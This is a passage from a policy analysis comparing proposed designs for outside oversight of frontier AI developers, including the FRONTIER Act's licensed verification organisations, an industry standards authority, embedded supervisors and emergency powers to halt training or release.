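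The FRONTIER Act gives a smaller job to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO would report every year on the private organisations that assess developers, including how many hold licences, whether they can meet demand and whether they are independent of the industry. It would not examine the developers themselves. The reports would still be valuable because the president can't dismiss the people who write them. Data on the whole market may also show the first signs that the industry has captured its assessors, such as assessors who depend on one client, before those signs are visible at any one company.

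### Licensed private assessors

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is the most detailed American proposal for expert oversight. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations, private assessors that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A developer would have to hire one only if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $5 billion over the previous three years and had spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

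| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Also publish a safety plan, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
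| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The annual auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety plan, but a company could fully follow a weak plan. The verification organisation therefore judges whether the plan is good enough.

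Illinois has already enacted a law requiring annual audits of frontier AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York. A yearly audit is much better than none, but it is infrequent for companies that change their systems so often.

The FRONTIER Act has strong access rules. A verification organisation could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and the developer could impose only narrow security rules. The organisation would report at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften it first. State attorneys general could also request the reports, which is a useful safeguard because the president appoints neither them nor the verification organisations.

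The assessors would also have good reason to be critical. Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. In return, assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity would leave little remedy against a careless assessor.

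The standard assessors must apply is a bigger problem. The bill defines acceptable risk as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how easily someone could misuse a model, but has no special authority to decide how many deaths a medical breakthrough is worth. Assessors should report their estimate of the risk separately from their opinion on whether it is worth taking, so that an elected official can accept the estimate but reject the opinion.

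Assessors could not stop a release. The bill requires developers to describe how they will respond to assessors' recommendations, but does not itself require them to follow those recommendations. Commerce's regulations could, however, require corrective action in some circumstances. Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, and only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the administration is close to the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump lobbied the board of the chipmaker Nvidia in November to reinstate its chief executive. The Secretary may therefore hesitate to suspend an important company's model.

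CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, supported its audit provisions. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but it wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill aims to override.

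That part of the bill may change. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but a week later she had not released its text. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

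### The industry's own standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different expert body in July. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, receives its funding from them and is supervised by a federal agency. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

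Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The plan stalled when a draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies then decided to set up a body without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

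The most important difference from FINRA is that a developer that disliked the new authority's findings could presumably leave. A brokerage firm can't simply ignore FINRA, because a government regulator backs it. Leicht reports that many observers expect the new authority to have little power, and expect members who are sceptical about safety to weaken its standards.

Gadinis, a law professor, thinks that a body outside government can become independent. He also thinks the overseer has to be outside government, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss the head of any new federal AI agency. His model is the international committee that the accounting profession set up in 1973 to write standards and ran as a club for a quarter of a century. The American securities regulator then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 its board became independent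 of the firms that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their posts at the firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009 securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but had no other say in it.

This is a good design for appointments, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. But the club took 28 years to become independent, and did so only when a regulator with real power insisted. The accountants also had an advantage, because they already knew how to add up a company's debts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for testing frontier models, so a standards board may end up writing rules for measurements that nobody can yet make.

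### Money, assessors and secrets

Critics of private assessment worry most about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that proved nearly worthless. A developer that can choose and pay its assessor could similarly look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act bans payment by results for annual auditors, and it bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. For verification organisations, it leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also sets no minimum term for their work, so a developer might replace an assessor after an unwelcome report.

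The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the money by purpose. Only neutral funders could pay for writing the standards, while the industry would pay for shared testing equipment that any assessor could use. The article notes that FINRA tries to protect itself by having more public governors than industry ones, but that the public members' interests can shift over time. Philanthropy is another source of funding. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, relies on it and refuses corporate donations. But donors can lose interest, and constant assessment needs dependable income.

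More simply, the government could charge each developer a fee and assign it an assessor. The FRONTIER Act already has Commerce collect registration fees from developers, so this would be a modest extension. The industry would still pay, but no company could reward a particular assessor. The government would gain influence over who got the work, which is also a risk, but drawing lots among the licensed organisations would limit that influence.

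The shortage of assessors is harder to fix. The newsletter writer amuse argues in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that if only a few firms qualify as assessors, queues could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban, protecting established ones. The bill partly addresses this by requiring only the largest developers, probably about five companies, to use a licensed verification organisation. If each needed ten assessors at a time, the total would be 50. Finding them would be difficult because most people with the skill work for the developers, but Norway's EOS Committee employs 27 staff to oversee the secret services of a much smaller country.

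A single body such as the one Hassabis proposes would use scarce experts efficiently, since the same team could test every company's models. But, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Several assessors, each working at one company and taking nothing off site, would be harder to steal from all at once, but less able to notice that two companies had the same fault. They would therefore need a secure way to compare findings.

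### Constant supervision and the power to halt training

Leicht wants outsiders present at every leading developer at all times, reading internal messages and logs and questioning executives. He thinks they should watch the company as well as its products, because some of the most dangerous choices are about how to train a model, and developers make them long before there is a finished model to test.

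He would use private organisations such as METR because, he argues, the government lacks the expertise and its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. A team built inside one department might therefore lose its purpose if another won. METR's staff also already know the developers' people and habits, and he dislikes the idea of government officials being stationed permanently inside private companies.

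Leicht concedes that this familiarity could lead to capture, but expects the problem to shrink once assessors no longer depend on the companies for access. That seems right, since compulsory access would remove the pressure METR felt when it drafted its OpenAI report, though friendships could still influence assessors.

He is less persuasive on how anyone would act on a warning. Since he doubts that Congress will legislate in time, he would have the White House call a company's chief executive and ask for an investigation or a change. He admits that this is objectionable. It might work quickly, because most companies are afraid of offending the administration. But a government quarrelling with one developer could call that company more often than the others, and the public would never hear about the calls. The FRONTIER Act would forbid this approach for imminent catastrophic risks. Any federal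 official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds only through the act's emergency procedure.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other regulation would work and the aim justifies the risk. The largest developers probably meet this test. Testing before release would miss unreleased prototypes, and fixed rules soon go out of date. The case for supervision is weaker for a small company that releases one model a year.

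Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor the power to halt training. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could also halt it, since they cover development as well as release. An early halt can be more useful than a late one, because someone can steal a finished model before its release, and it is easier to reverse. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume where they stopped, though they lose time and pay for idle computers. A supervisor could therefore order a pause of a few days on weaker evidence than it would need to ban a product. But it would have to know that training was under way, which again requires people or monitoring inside the company.

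### A release that an assessor thinks unsafe

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days, and an assessor concludes today that the model would give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. An earlier assessment found the developer's safeguards adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on whether the assessor considers the danger imminent. If so, the assessor must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for acting, but could issue a provisional order on day four, with six days to spare. The Secretary would first have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, if there was time. The order would take effect when the company received it, and Congress would learn of it by day seven.

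The company could request a hearing by day 14 and get a decision within 30 days of asking. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the Secretary made the order final. The provisional order would lapse on day 49 at the latest, and a final one would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The bill requires only final orders to be published, so the public might not learn of the danger for weeks.

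If the assessor thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, the procedure is too slow:

| Day | What the FRONTIER Act requires |
|---|---|
| 7 | The assessor sends a supplementary report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 10 | Nothing; the developer can release the model |
| 14 | The developer tells the assessor how it will respond |
| 21 | The assessor gives an opinion on the response |
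| 28 | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

These dates are deadlines, and a worried assessor could move faster. The definition of an imminent risk also includes an "impending" risk, which might well cover a release ten days away. But an assessor should not have to stretch a definition to delay a release. The bill could say that a developer may not release a model until it has answered a supplementary report and the assessor has given an opinion.

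Gottheimer's bill deals with this case better. The developer could not release the model on day ten unless the NSA's review was complete or overdue. A review could take up to 60 days. If the NSA agreed with the assessor, the developer would generally have to act on the NSA's recommendations before release. A private assessor who disagreed with the NSA would have no formal power under the bill, and the public might never find out about the disagreement.

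Under the industry's plan, the assessor would presumably warn the new authority and the company. A responsible company could postpone the release that afternoon, faster than under either bill. But if the company refused, nobody has said what the authority could do, and the government would learn of the danger only if someone chose to tell it.

### The designs side by side

| Overseer and status | Access | Skill | Independence | Powers | Speed |
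|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and CAISI (operating) | If the developer agrees | High, especially on hacking | Weak; the government is also a customer | Cannot block a release | Up to 30 days' access before wider release |
| Gottheimer's NSA review (bill) | Compulsory before release | High, with secret knowledge | Weak; the NSA belongs to the Pentagon | Release generally waits for fixes | 30 to 60 days, then the developer can go ahead |
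| European Commission (powers in force) | Compulsory | Can bring in outside experts | Good from developers | Market restrictions and fines | Unproven |
| UK AI Security Institute (operating) | If the developer agrees | High | Part of government, but publishes findings | Cannot block a release | Before launch, if invited |
| Congressional committees (operating) | Subpoenas | Depends on staff | Good from the president, but partisan | Publicity and new laws | Usually after an incident |
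| Annual auditors (enacted in Illinois; also in the FRONTIER Act) | Compulsory under the bill | The bill requires experience of AI safety | Developer pays, but not by result | Can only report | Yearly |
| Licensed verification organisations (FRONTIER Act) | Compulsory and continuing | High, if enough assessors exist | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Can warn the Commerce Secretary, who can halt a model | 72 hours if danger is imminent, otherwise up to four weeks |
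| Industry standards authority (planned) | Depends on membership | Probably high | Weak while the industry controls it | Not yet defined | Immediate if the company agrees |
| Leicht's embedded assessors (proposal) | Constant | High, but few people | Better if access is compulsory | Can alert the White House | Potentially hours |
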